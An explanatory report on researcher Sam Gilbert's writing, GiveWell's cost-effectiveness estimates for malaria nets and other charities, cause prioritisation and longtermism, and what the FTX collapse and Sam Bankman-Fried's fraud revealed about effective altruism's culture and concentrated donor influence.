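# Sam Gilbert and the strengths and weaknesses of effective altruism

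## Who is Sam Gilbert, and what has he written about effective altruism?

Sam Gilbert is an entrepreneur, an affiliated researcher at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (formerly the Bennett Institute), and the author of *Good Data* (2021). He writes mostly about technology companies, crypto and AI policy. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible, and the movement around that project. It grew out of moral philosophy and charity evaluation in the late 2000s. Its members have since put money and careers into malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI.

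No essay by Gilbert on effective altruism has come to light, nor one on longtermism, the strand of the movement concerned with the far future, so his view of the movement is unknown. Other people have produced a good deal of evidence on two questions that any assessment of the movement would have to answer. The first is whether choosing charities by evidence does as much good as supporters think, and how far donors can trust the numbers. The second is what the fall of the movement's most famous donor, the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, revealed about its culture and about who held influence in it.

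### Where the movement came from

Discussions of effective altruism usually start with "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) quotes its central thought experiment, in which a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save the child by wading in and muddying their clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by ought to do so. Singer explains this by arguing that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. People in rich countries can prevent deaths far away by giving up things that matter about as much as clean clothes. If distance makes no moral difference, they ought to do that too.

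Critics can reject the claim that distance doesn't matter, or object that a principle with no stopping point asks too much. The argument also assumes that donations save lives, and this factual premise mattered more for what came later. A rescuer at the pond can see whether the rescue worked, but someone who donates to a charity on another continent can't, and some charities achieve very little. Singer's conclusion therefore has practical force only if someone finds out which donations save lives and how much it costs to do so.

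Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded one of the movement's first organisations, the charity evaluator GiveWell, in 2007. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. A careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. That year the Oxford groups named their umbrella body the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the label spread to the whole movement. By 2015 the movement had two popular books, Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*.

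In long critical notes posted on the movement's own forum, the physicist Michael Nielsen describes how effective altruism spread in two decades from a few moral philosophers to thousands or tens of thousands of people, some of them extremely rich. By narrower counts, it had around 7,000 active members in the early 2020s, with about $46 billion pledged to its causes. Few movements of that size have had so much to spend, and a large share of the money came from a handful of donors.

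Under the definition Nielsen quotes, effective altruism means working out how to benefit others as much as possible, then acting on the answer. Arguments about it often go wrong because people mean different things by the first part. On a thin reading, it means only that when you set out to do good, more is better than less, which is hard to object to. The thicker reading adds that good consists mainly in the welfare of people and animals, that we should add welfare up and maximise it, and that methods such as randomised trials and cost-effectiveness analysis are the way to find out how. Someone can accept the thin claim and reject most of the thick one, so defending the thin claim does not answer an objection to the thick one.

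### The working vocabulary

*The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (Rubenstein, 2016), a review of the two 2015 books, opens with Carol Sue Snowden, a librarian in Columbus, Ohio, who lived frugally for thirty years and left more than $1 million to the city's library and seven local schools. Most people would admire that. An effective altruist advising Snowden would have begun with *cause prioritisation*, which means comparing whole problems, such as malaria and pandemics, to decide where extra money or work does the most good. The comparison usually looks at how large a problem is, how neglected it is and how easily more money would reduce it. On those criteria, malaria in Nigeria would probably rank above schools in Columbus.

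Within a cause, the main tool is the *cost-effectiveness estimate*, a calculation of how much good a given sum achieves. If a $1 million programme of mosquito nets averts 200 deaths, it costs $5,000 per death averted, and a donor can compare that with the same figure for another programme. The hard part is estimating the number of deaths averted, because nobody can directly observe how many people would have died without the nets.

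Effective altruists can compare uncertain projects by *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, or EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. Suppose a second $1 million grant funds research with a 1% chance of averting 50,000 deaths and a 99% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.01 × 50,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 500 deaths averted. That is more than the figure for the nets, even though the research will almost certainly fail. Whether a donor should prefer the research is one of the oldest disputes about the method, and the dispute is sharper when the 1% is a guess.

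*Longtermism* is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It doesn't strictly depend on expected value reasoning, but the two are easily combined. If humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can have greater expected value than any programme for the living. This reasoning shifted part of the movement's focus from bed nets towards the risks of engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Many people who sympathise with effective altruism stop agreeing with it at this point.

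*Earning to give* means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. The standard example, now an awkward one, is Bankman-Fried. *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), published by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reproduces an account in which the young Bankman-Fried told MacAskill that he wanted a career in animal welfare, and MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more by earning a fortune and giving it away. Bankman-Fried went into finance and then crypto, and founded the exchange FTX. In 2022 he and his FTX associates financed the *FTX Future Fund*, which made grants to longtermist projects. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund collapsed too.

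### Gilbert's career and subjects

Gilbert came to research from business. His current Bennett Institute profile, *Sam Gilbert*, lists senior posts at the bank Santander and the credit-data company Experian, followed by the pet insurer ManyPets, where he was the first employee and the chief marketing officer. StateUp, a firm he advises, calls him a co-founder of ManyPets. He has a first degree in history and English from Oxford and a master's in international relations and politics from Cambridge. He specialised in data-driven marketing in those jobs, and this carried over into his research. According to The Conversation, his interests include new methods for social science using Google search data, data ethics, and the political legitimacy of big technology companies.

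Gilbert treats what people type into a search box as evidence of what they are doing or worrying about. An earlier Bennett Institute profile includes a 2020 BBC News piece on whether search engines could predict the spread of coronavirus. In 2023 he used the same technique to study ChatGPT, and found from American searches that its leading uses were job applications and homework. His book *Good Data: An Optimist's Guide to Our Digital Future* came out in April 2021.

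His academic articles since then have focused on technology. He and Amanda Greene published "Social Media and Mass Empowerment" in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. The article is a step towards a theory of when digital power is legitimate. His most recent listed work is a 2026 study of generative AI and scientific creativity, written with Steven Wooding.

Two items on the list are closer to effective altruism's concerns. One is a 2022 paper in *PLoS One*, written with Roberto Foa and Mark Fabian, on people's subjective well-being during the pandemic. Effective altruists also care about measuring well-being, because they want to compare ways of improving it. The other is a 2024 article on what technology funded by targeted advertising does for the global south. Going by their titles, though, neither is about where to give.

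The profile lists only key publications, so it could omit a blog post, talk or social media thread on effective altruism. His name is also common enough that a byline alone would not show that such a piece was his.

### The texts that come closest

If Gilbert had discussed effective altruism in passing, he would most likely have done so in his writing on crypto, which made Bankman-Fried's fortune, or on AI, whose dangers are a central longtermist concern.

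In a January post, *Policymakers, web3, and the metaverse*, Gilbert (2022) asked how seriously governments should take "web3", a proposed rebuilding of the web on blockchain technology. Enthusiasts wanted to replace companies such as Uber and Spotify with organisations that run on self-executing code and give workers and creators a stake. Gilbert said the benefits over existing payment platforms, or over unions and workers on boards, were not yet clear, though he thought competition authorities might consider the idea. He worried more about ordinary consumers. Twenty-four football clubs in Europe's top leagues had launched "fan tokens", which let supporters vote on matters like a new goal celebration but were also volatile assets that anyone could trade for profit.

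The post is sharpest on incentives. Gilbert argued that venture capital funds had more money than credible things to spend it on, and that holders of cryptocurrencies needed to keep up demand for their coins. Web3, he wrote, gave them "a legitimating story" for what regulators might otherwise treat as pure speculation. The post came out ten months before FTX failed, and the argument has held up well. But it doesn't mention FTX or Bankman-Fried, or discuss philanthropy.

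A fuller policy brief, the Bennett Institute's *Crypto, Web3 and the Metaverse* (2022), followed on 10 March. According to its online summary, the brief covers "the crypto movement's ideological origins", then provides primers on the technology and discusses policy. The summary does not mention effective altruism or its donors. In June 2022 Gilbert also wrote a memo on the political economy of the metaverse for Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

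The AI brief, *Generative AI* (Glenster and Gilbert, 2023), comes closer to the topic. Glenster and Gilbert wrote it for British policymakers in October 2023 and focused on productivity. They thought it unrealistic for the UK to lead in building the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, given the capital and computing power required, and wanted the country to become good at applying them instead. They also called for an AI Bill to put ethical rules into law, including a ban on high-risk uses, for example in running critical infrastructure.

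In one sentence of its introduction, the brief recognises the debate over whether AI research might produce a superintelligence that threatens humanity. Its authors "do not enter into it here", partly because a government taskforce was already working on AI safety. They later reproduce a parliamentary committee's list of twelve challenges posed by AI, the last of which is "The Existential challenge". There they say they are not denying the importance of AI safety, but will consider only risks that stand in the way of productivity. Elsewhere they list AI safety products among those British researchers might usefully develop.

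Inferring a view of longtermism from this would be a stretch. The two authors were writing about productivity and left existential risk to the people working on it. Either a sceptic about that risk or someone worried about it could have written those sentences. They never mention effective altruism or its funders, even where they had an opportunity. Their table of AI companies lists the $450 million that Anthropic raised in May 2023 but omits its earlier backers, of whom FTX had been one of the largest.

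Gilbert's optimism about data in *Good Data* doesn't imply that he favours effective altruism's use of numbers to guide giving. Search records show what people did, and an analyst can often check a prediction made from them within weeks. An estimate of dollars per death averted depends on what would have happened without the programme, and comparing causes also requires a judgement about how much different lives and benefits count. Someone could trust search data completely and still doubt these estimates and comparisons. Gilbert's wariness about crypto speculation also doesn't settle what he would say about grants funded by its profits.

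## What do evidence-based giving and cause prioritisation get right, and where do their numbers mislead?

The best argument for evidence-based giving is that some programmes do far more good per dollar than others. GiveWell (2023) compares a programme that saves a life for $50,000 with one that does it for $5,000, roughly its estimate for its top-rated charities. A donor who picks the cheaper programme saves ten times as many lives with the same money. When the gap is that wide, an estimate can be fairly inaccurate and still useful. If the $5,000 turned out to be $10,000, the donor would still have chosen the better programme. The numbers mislead people who use them for much finer comparisons, or who trust a calculation with no trial behind it as much as one that has a trial.

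### From a trial to the cost of a life

One of GiveWell's four current Top Charities is the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bed nets for mass distribution. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives the whole calculation for Uganda, starting from an arbitrary grant of $1 million.

The first step is to work out how many children the money protects. Delivering a net cost $4.25. GiveWell assumed that people use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each one, and that 17% of those people are under five. Dividing $4.25 by 0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17 gives about $22 for each young child who sleeps under a net, so $1 million covers about 45,000 children. In Uganda a net protects for about two years, so the total is roughly 89,000 child-years of protection.

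The trials come in next. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45%. After several adjustments, including one for mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide, GiveWell arrived at a 51% cut in malaria deaths per year of protection. It put a Ugandan child's yearly risk of dying from malaria and associated causes, without a net, at 0.64%. That gives:

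89,000 × 0.0064 × 0.51 ≈ 290 deaths averted

$1,000,000 ÷ 290 ≈ $3,400 per death averted

GiveWell then adjusted for factors the trials couldn't measure. For Uganda, it reduced the estimated benefit by 32% because other funders might have paid for some of the nets anyway. That adjustment alone raises the cost from $3,400 to $5,000, which is close to the final figure.

To compare nets with programmes that do other kinds of good, GiveWell converts all benefits into one unit. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, and averting the death of a child under five counts as 116. Averting the 290 deaths is therefore worth about 34,000 units, or 0.034 units per dollar. GiveWell's benchmark, which stands for the value of giving cash to very poor people, is about 0.003 units per dollar, so the child deaths averted alone make nets roughly ten times as good as the benchmark. Deaths averted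 among older people, higher earnings in later life and the remaining adjustments brought the final figure to 15.5 times the benchmark.

The 116 is a moral judgement that no trial could have produced. Several other inputs are also weak. GiveWell thought the 0.64% death rate could plausibly be anything from 0.3% to 0.9%, and that range alone moves the final figure from 8 to 21 times the benchmark. Higher earnings made up 32% of the benefits in Uganda, even after GiveWell had discounted the studies behind them by 70%, and GiveWell said it was nervous about relying on those studies so heavily. In September 2026 it still called its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and told readers not to take them literally.

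The benchmark can mislead as well. GiveWell used to express its results as multiples of "cash", meaning the programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people money without conditions. New research then convinced GiveWell that this programme does three to four times as much good as it had thought. GiveWell kept the benchmark at about its old value and stopped tying it to GiveDirectly. By GiveWell's own figures, a net programme that scores 16 is therefore only about four or five times as good as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. Quoting the old multiples as a comparison with real cash transfers overstates the advantage of nets by a factor of three or four.

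### What GiveWell found when it checked

In late 2023 GiveWell asked some of its own staff to look for flaws in the case for its Top Charities. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (GiveWell, 2024) reports that GiveWell had relied on trials about thirty years old when it assumed that only 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get mosquito nets without a campaign. Clinics now hand out nets too. The team's first guess was that clinics would reach 25% to 50% of children under three, which would lower the programme's cost-effectiveness by 15% to 30%.

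They also compared two standard sources of child mortality data for the Nigerian states where one of the charities works, and found that states with high death rates in one source tended to have low ones in the other. This is alarming because the data helps decide where the money goes. GiveWell still found no error that significantly undermined the case for the four charities, and guessed that fixing the problems would redirect 2% to 12% of that year's grants.

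A harder test is to check how old grants turned out. GiveWell staff did this for four grants in a 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*. New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums for getting infants vaccinated, received $17 million in 2020. GiveWell had predicted about 4,000 deaths averted and now thinks it was about 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half the expected $40 per child. Evidence Action installed chlorine dispensers at water points, but only about a third as many people used them as GiveWell had predicted. The charity's own monitoring had missed this. GiveWell noticed because a separate study it was funding in Kenya, in some of the same areas, found much less chlorine in people's water.

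So the estimates were out by a factor of two in one case and three in the other, in opposite directions. Errors of that size are too small to close a tenfold gap, but they are much larger than the difference between a programme that scores 8 and one that scores 10. Alex Cohen, who leads the reviews, admitted that staff are tempted to treat such scores as precise. The 8,000 comes from the old model with better inputs, not from a count of children, and GiveWell has no new trial of the programme at scale.

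The review of a 2023 net grant in the DRC is better evidence. Net campaigns reach the country's provinces at different times, so children born around the same time can have very different amounts of protection. GiveWell used a large household survey to compare them and found that the campaigns cut young children's risk of death by around a quarter, close to what it had predicted. The comparison covered deaths from all causes, so it didn't depend on anyone correctly identifying malaria as the cause. GiveWell did the analysis itself, which calls for some caution, but this is about as close as a distant donor gets to seeing whether a donation saved lives. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, an independent researcher has since tried to replicate the analysis, and GiveWell is reviewing the results and plans to submit the work for peer review.

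The same survey showed how fast nets wear out. Just after a campaign, more than 80% of babies under one slept under a net. Two years later about half did, and after three years the predicted figure was about 20%.

These findings informed the largest grant GiveWell has ever made, $276 million to AMF in May 2026. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths. The money will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell estimates that only 46 million extra nets will reach people, because the Global Fund, a large international health funder, would have paid for some without the grant. The model now reflects the criticism from 2023 by assuming that around 25% of children would sleep under a net without mass campaigns.

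GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as good as the benchmark, with a 25th percentile of 5.4 and a 75th of 20.8. Its bar for funding anything was 6. These figures imply a bit more than a one-in-four chance that GiveWell's biggest grant falls below that bar. Even at 5.4, the nets would do a great deal of good. The estimate strongly supports buying nets but only weakly supports ranking them above another programme that scores 12.

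### Why the totals don't divide

GiveWell (2019) reports, in a running tally it updated in October 2026, that it has directed more than $3.5 billion to the organisations and grants it recommends. It expects the money it directed from 2009 through 2025 to avert more than 430,000 deaths. A year earlier, the figures being cited were $2.6 billion and about 340,000 deaths.

GiveWell (2021), on a page it revised in November 2025, ties the 340,000 deaths averted to the $1.45 billion that its current Top Charities received up to January 2025. That is about $4,300 per death averted, which is within the range of averages in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, $3,500 to $5,500. The rest of the $2.6 billion went to other programmes or came later. Some of it saved lives that aren't in the 340,000, and some was for other things, such as research. Dividing the full $2.6 billion by 340,000 gives about $7,600,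 but this isn't the cost of saving a life because the two totals cover different money.

The newer totals have the same problem. The $3.5 billion runs to September 2026 and includes the huge DRC grant, but the estimate of 430,000 deaths averted only covers money directed through 2025, so it leaves out the 67,000 deaths GiveWell expects the grant to avert.

The next donor should expect to pay more than even $4,300, because that figure is an average over past grants and charities tend to use the best opportunities first. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that can spend $1 million in an area with a lot of malaria, at $5,000 per life saved, and then $2 million in an area with less, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000.

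This matters more as the money grows. GiveWell's funding bar fell from 8 times the benchmark in November 2025 to 6 times by the following May, and GiveWell sets the bar partly by how much money it expects to have available. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the grant-maker that works with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Very large grants can also change what other funders do. GiveWell will pay for roughly two thirds of the DRC campaigns, and it lists the risk that other funders will cut back in response as one of its main uncertainties.

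### Comparing whole problems

Everything so far compares programmes within global health. To compare whole problems, effective altruists can turn the three criteria of cause prioritisation into a product of three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The first ratio is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and the world spends $50 million a year fighting it. Solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives. Suppose also that a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 2% increase, so it saves 1,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 200 lives, at $5,000 each. If the world were already spending $5 billion, the same $1 million would be a 0.02% increase and would save two lives.

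The percentages cancel, so the formula is true by definition and adds no information beyond what people put into it. It is still useful because people are drawn to enormous problems, and to work out the third ratio they have to consider how many others are already working on them.

Tractability is usually the weak point. It measures how much of a problem another 1% of spending would solve, which is most of what the donor wanted to know, and it can change as spending rises. Some problems are neglected because nobody has found anything that works. Others need a large sum before anything happens, so the first million achieves nothing and the five-hundredth achieves a lot.

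Coefficient Giving uses a single cost-effectiveness bar across causes, and tries to shift money until it expects the last dollar to do about the same amount of good in each. This rule is sensible as long as the estimates for each cause are of similar quality, but often they aren't, as the following illustration shows.

At $5,000 per life, $1 million saves 200 lives. Suppose someone instead spent the money on reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of lives saved is 8 billion multiplied by the reduction in risk, so a reduction of 1 in 40 million would also save an expected 200 lives.

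| Fall in the risk of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by $1 million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in 40 million | 200, the same as the nets |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |

In the top row the catastrophe project is four times as good as nets, and in the bottom row it is 25 times worse. Nobody can measure which row is right, because there is no trial to run and a century without a catastrophe would look the same in all three. Estimates for pandemics are based on a bit more evidence, since there have been pandemics, but the effect of one grant on the chance of the very worst one is still a guess.

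A defender can reply that donors still have to choose even if they refuse to guess. A donor who wants to save the most lives and gives the whole million to nets is acting as if the fall were smaller than 1 in 40 million. This seems right to a point, and it is a good reason not to treat unmeasurable risks as zero, but it isn't a reason to trust the resulting ranking. If the guess can change by a factor of a hundred without anyone being able to show that it is wrong, the ranking depends far more on the guess than on the arithmetic.

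Longtermist assumptions make this worse. Counting a thousand future people for every person alive today lowers the break-even point to 1 in 40 billion, at which almost any project with a plausible story beats the nets. By contrast, people could check the estimate for Evidence Action's dispensers by testing the water, and they found it was wrong by a factor of three.

### Justice, and what trials leave out

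Some objections would apply even if the numbers were certain. The political theorist Iason Gabriel, whose criticisms target the thick reading of effective altruism, objects on grounds of justice that a total of welfare leaves out who gets the benefits. In one of his cases, a donor chooses between helping the very poorest, who are hard to help, and helping slightly better-off people who will gain more from the same money. A donor who only maximises welfare will always choose the second group, so the worst-off will keep losing out.

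This objection applies to trial-backed giving too, and better data wouldn't answer it. GiveWell's units do favour the poor, because doubling someone's consumption costs less the less they have, but they give no extra weight to the worst-off as such. GiveWell also assigns 116 units to preventing the death of a young child and 73 to preventing the death of anyone over five, which people who think every death matters equally will reject. With bed nets the conflict is probably milder than in Gabriel's example, since mass campaigns try to cover whole provinces and the people they protect are mostly very poor. It would become real if a charity skipped villages that motorbikes can't reach. Interviewers in the DRC heard that distributors took boats to such places, and a strict cost-per-life rule might have ruled out those trips.

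Gabriel argues that trials and health statistics capture benefits to individuals that researchers can count, so donors who rely on them will undervalue things like political reform. This objection applies directly to giving like GiveWell's, but it had more force when nearly all the money followed trials. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* shows that 71% of the $427 million it directed that year went to programmes other than its Top Charities, including some grants to promote policy change, although GiveWell attributes the shift to the Top Charities' needs that year.

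One of the grants in the 2026 webinar shows how hard it is to judge a grant's effect without a trial. Results for Development helped the Tanzanian government get amoxicillin, which treats pneumonia, into its health facilities. The share of facilities with the drug in stock rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022. But the government already wanted to do this, so stocks might have risen without the grant. GiveWell looked at other medicines that the grant didn't cover and found that supplies of those had risen too, but more slowly. Its researchers think the grant did about as much good as they expected, but say it is hard to be confident about that. Helping governments may well be worth it, but a donor who insists on a trial would never find out whether it is.

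Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, reply that many of Gabriel's criticisms mistake effective altruism for roughly utilitarianism applied to global poverty and health, with randomised trials and disability-adjusted life years (a measure of healthy life lost to illness and early death) as its tools. They say the movement is much broader in its ethics, causes and methods.

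This is a fair description of the movement. An effective altruist can give priority to the worst-off, or fund political campaigns, without contradicting the basic idea. It is weaker as a defence, because an objection to how GiveWell weighs lives still applies to GiveWell, whatever other effective altruists believe. Much of the work the reply points to beyond global health and trials also relies on estimates that nobody can check. The wider movement therefore avoids the charge of valuing only what it can measure, but it faces the problem raised by the 1 in 40 million figure.

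## What did the collapse of FTX show about effective altruism's culture and concentrated influence?

The collapse of FTX showed that effective altruism had come to depend on a donor whom its organisations had no power to check and some of its members no longer trusted. The collapse is weaker evidence that the movement's ideas made him a criminal. The movement still relies on a few very rich people, and by 2026 the sums were larger.

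### From earning to give to bankruptcy

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and gave him the advice about earning to give. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street. When he left, MacAskill offered him a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. At about the same time, Bankman-Fried started a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been the centre's president. People from the movement had therefore worked in his businesses from the start, before the FTX exchange was founded in 2019.

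By September 2022 the Future Fund had committed about $160 million. Some of this went to the movement's own institutions, including $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the fund, had co-founded the centre, and advised Longview. Whatever his part in those two grants, the same small group advised the donor and ran the organisations that received the money.

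In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange couldn't pay, because Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

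Sam Bankman-Fried has spent 2026 trying to undo his fraud conviction. A judge refused him a new trial in April. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon in June, the same week an appeals court upheld the conviction. He petitioned the Supreme Court in September. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that he wants the justices to decide whether prosecutors could use evidence of customers' losses, and whether the Constitution limits a fine as large as his $11.02 billion forfeiture. The government's response was due on 16 November.

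### Did expected value make him reckless?

Suppose a donor has $1 million and can bet on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. Heads doubles the stake and tails loses it. Each dollar staked is worth 0.6 × $2 = $1.20 on average, so someone who wants to maximise expected money will stake everything. The odds are the same after a win, so they will stake everything again.

| Bets in a row | Expected money | Chance of having anything left | Money if every bet wins |
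|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2 million | 60% | $2 million |
| 5 | $2.5 million | 7.8% | $32 million |
| 10 | $6.2 million | 0.6% | $1.02 billion |
| 20 | $38 million | 0.004% | $1.05 trillion |

The average keeps rising because it includes a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, but almost everyone who makes ten bets ends up with nothing. A more cautious player might stake only a fifth of their money each time. The most likely result of ten bets is six wins and four losses, which would leave this player with about $1.22 million. Staking a fifth maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a measure on which every doubling is equally valuable however rich the player is.

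Most people are cautious with their own money because a second million would improve their lives much less than the first. Earning to give seems to remove this reason for caution. If the second million buys as many bed nets as the first, it saves about as many lives, so a donor should accept risks that a selfish person would refuse.

That is a reasonable argument for someone whose donations are a small part of a large pool. It fails for a donor who supplies much of the pool, because the best opportunities run out, as GiveWell's falling funding bar suggests. A donor on that scale also does a lot of damage by going bankrupt, since charities hire staff and make plans based on the promised money.

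Bankman-Fried took the argument very far. On a 2022 podcast, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. He said he would, with one caveat about how the worlds interacted. When Cowen objected that this was a path to non-existence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to an enormously valuable existence. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified at his trial that he didn't think rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" had a place in his utilitarianism.

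This is good evidence about Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk, and Ellison's testimony, if accurate, connects it to his attitude to honesty. But plenty of people love risk and don't take other people's money. His appeal confused the two issues by defending the bets he made, although he had lied to get the money for them. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), he complained that the jury should have heard that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. The court replied that the fraud on customers happened as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it.

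By the summer of 2026 the bankruptcy estate had paid out 105% of customers' approved claims, though some claims are still in dispute, according to EconoTimes. The estate values each claim in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, so someone who had one bitcoin on the exchange has a claim for roughly $17,000 and missed bitcoin's later rise in price. Customers had carried the risk without agreeing to it, while the profits from a lucky bet would have gone to Bankman-Fried and his causes.

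MacAskill wrote within days of the collapse that if FTX's leaders had deceived customers and misused their money, they had entirely abandoned the movement's principles. He cited passages from his own book and Ord's, an essay by Karnofsky on the dangers of maximising, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles. All of these predate the bankruptcy, so he was appealing to an existing rule. He also said he was ashamed if the goodwill attached to his ideas had helped to launder a fraud.

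The reply accurately states what the movement teaches, but it doesn't show that the teaching was effective. Someone who believes that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and who trusts his own calculations, can always find a case where the rule against lying seems to do more harm than good. Telling him that honesty has better consequences in the long run only helps if he believes this applies to him.

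One case of fraud can't show whether these ideas make fraud more likely. Thousands of people held them and stole nothing, and Bernie Madoff didn't need them to run his Ponzi scheme. They may have given Bankman-Fried a justification for things he would have done anyway.

### What people knew beforehand

About half of Alameda's staff, including Mac Aulay, left at the same time in early 2018. Their concerns included Bankman-Fried's business ethics. Time magazine reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the movement, including MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy. None of them said they had foreseen a fraud on the scale of FTX's.

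Other warnings were about the movement's exposure to him. *How could we have avoided this*, a post on the movement's forum, lists what members knew or could have known before the bankruptcy. His wealth was a very high proportion of the money committed to effective altruism, so his ruin would be a disaster for everyone else. Peter Wildeford, a researcher in the movement, had pointed out the possible risk to its reputation six months before the bankruptcy. Reports questioning the past conduct of FTX's chief compliance officer had been public since August 2021.

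In September 2022, a pseudonymous critic, Sven Rone, warned that effective altruism's reliance on ultra-wealthy people like Bankman-Fried could conflict with its mission, and that its members didn't seem to see this. Carmichael (2023) opens *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* with this warning and calls it prescient.

None of this amounted to knowing that FTX was spending customers' deposits. Professional investors had far more reason to look and missed it, so it would be unfair to expect a charity to have done better. Even a crypto trader who complained to a friend in August 2022 that the exchange and Alameda were barely separate lost most of his savings on FTX.

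But the movement's leaders could have acted on what they knew without detecting the fraud. If former colleagues say a man can't be trusted, that is reason enough not to hold him up as a model for students choosing a career. A movement that gets much of its money from one volatile fortune also has good reason to spend it slowly and look for other donors. Some of these leaders knew Bankman-Fried personally, unlike most investors. In their defence, start-up founders often fall out, and from outside it is hard to tell an ordinary quarrel from a serious warning.

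Members also argued about what kind of check would have worked. Bankman-Fried and Ellison had been romantically involved while running two firms that should have operated independently, and some people thought anyone who knew about the relationship should have raised it. Others replied that the two firms stood to gain so much by colluding that only an audit could have reassured anyone, regardless of the relationship. A commenter who worked in financial risk answered that people take risks for partners that they wouldn't take for colleagues.

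The argument for an audit applies to investors, who could have demanded one, but a charity can't audit its donor's company. Most of what a charity can learn is softer information, such as what former staff think of the donor and which conflicts of interest he tolerates, so it has to take such information more seriously.

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. According to Effective Ventures, the firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. This addresses the worst suspicion, but it doesn't explain why doubts people voiced in 2018 had so little effect.

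Some members remained dissatisfied. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, another forum post, argued that the movement still had to work out what had contributed to the crime, for the sake of integrity rather than public relations. After MacAskill discussed the affair with the podcaster Sam Harris, *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA* criticized the two men for keeping to abstractions and never discussing how much the movement's leaders had known.

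The evidence supports a fairly narrow criticism of the culture. People who had worked with Bankman-Fried knew important things about him, and some of them spoke up, but the movement went on promoting him. Showing that its members handled this unusually badly is much harder, because banks, politicians and celebrities also took his money or lent him their names.

### The problem of arbitrary power

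The misjudgement would have mattered less if Bankman-Fried had been one donor among hundreds. In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, the political theorist Blunt objects to such concentrated influence on grounds that would apply even to an honest billionaire.

The idea of arbitrary power comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. On this view, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it have no way to contest how someone uses it.

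Large-scale philanthropy fits this description fairly well. A very rich donor can decide which diseases a country's clinics will treat, or which questions researchers can afford to study. The people affected didn't choose the donor and can't remove them, so they depend on the donor's goodwill. If that dependence is wrong, it is wrong even when the donor chooses well, and better cost-effectiveness estimates won't fix it. Longtermism makes the problem harder, because people who don't exist yet can't object to what someone does on their behalf.

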